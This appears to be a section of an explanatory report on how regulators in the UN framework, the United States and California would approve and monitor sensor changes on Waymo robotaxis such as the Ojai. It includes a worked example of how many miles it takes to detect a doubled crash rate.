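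Mutual recognition makes the assessor's judgement even more important. During the drafting, Switzerland's representative asked whether certain powers of approval authorities also applied in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval has those powers. If that authority accepts that a higher camera makes no difference, the other countries will normally have to rely on its decision.

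In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no comparable authority approves a vehicle type before sale. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, asked for comments on the draft global regulation and on how the American position might relate to future domestic rules. The June vote did not by itself make NHTSA responsible for examining the Ojai's sensors. China, by contrast, is preparing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

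A separate guidance document could make the UN rules more specific. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that should help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements in the same way and decide what evidence to provide. The drafters planned to submit a revised version to the working party's session on 14 to 18 September 2026. A short passage on sensor positions would fit well in the guidance, because authorities could use it to request evidence from each configuration without imposing one test on every vehicle.

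### How a problem with new sensors would come to light

None of these accounts of the Ojai and Cybertruck introductions mentions a recall or a crash that a regulator attributed to a change of sensors or vehicle. eWeek mentions one federal investigation of Waymo, which NHTSA opened after a robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The investigation concerns whether the vehicle was cautious enough for a school zone, and the collision happened before Waymo announced driverless operation of the Ojai.

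This is weak evidence that the change was harmless. By the time the first public riders boarded the Ojai, it had been carrying passengers without a driver for only a few months, and serious crashes are rare. An investigator would also have to separate the effect of the sensors from the effects of new software, a new vehicle body and new cities.

California's reporting rules should let the DMV calculate separate crash rates for Jaguars and Ojais, so that the large Jaguar fleet does not hide a problem with the new vehicle. Every permit holder must report each quarter how many miles each vehicle drove autonomously, and must also submit the crash reports it files with NHTSA. If the DMV asks about an incident, the company may have to provide the vehicle identification number and the software version.

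Even a doubled crash rate takes a while to detect. Suppose the Jaguars have two reported crashes per million miles and the Ojais have four. After a million miles, the Ojais would have about four crashes, but a fleet as safe as the Jaguars would have four or more about 14% of the time. After five million miles, the Ojais would have about 20 crashes, and a fleet as safe as the Jaguars would have 20 or more only about 0.4% of the time.

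The same comparison is harder when the sensors change on an existing model. If Waymo fitted 13 cameras to half of its Jaguars, the mileage reports would still list them all as Jaguars. The DMV would need a record of which vehicles had which sensors, and the reporting rules do not specifically require one.
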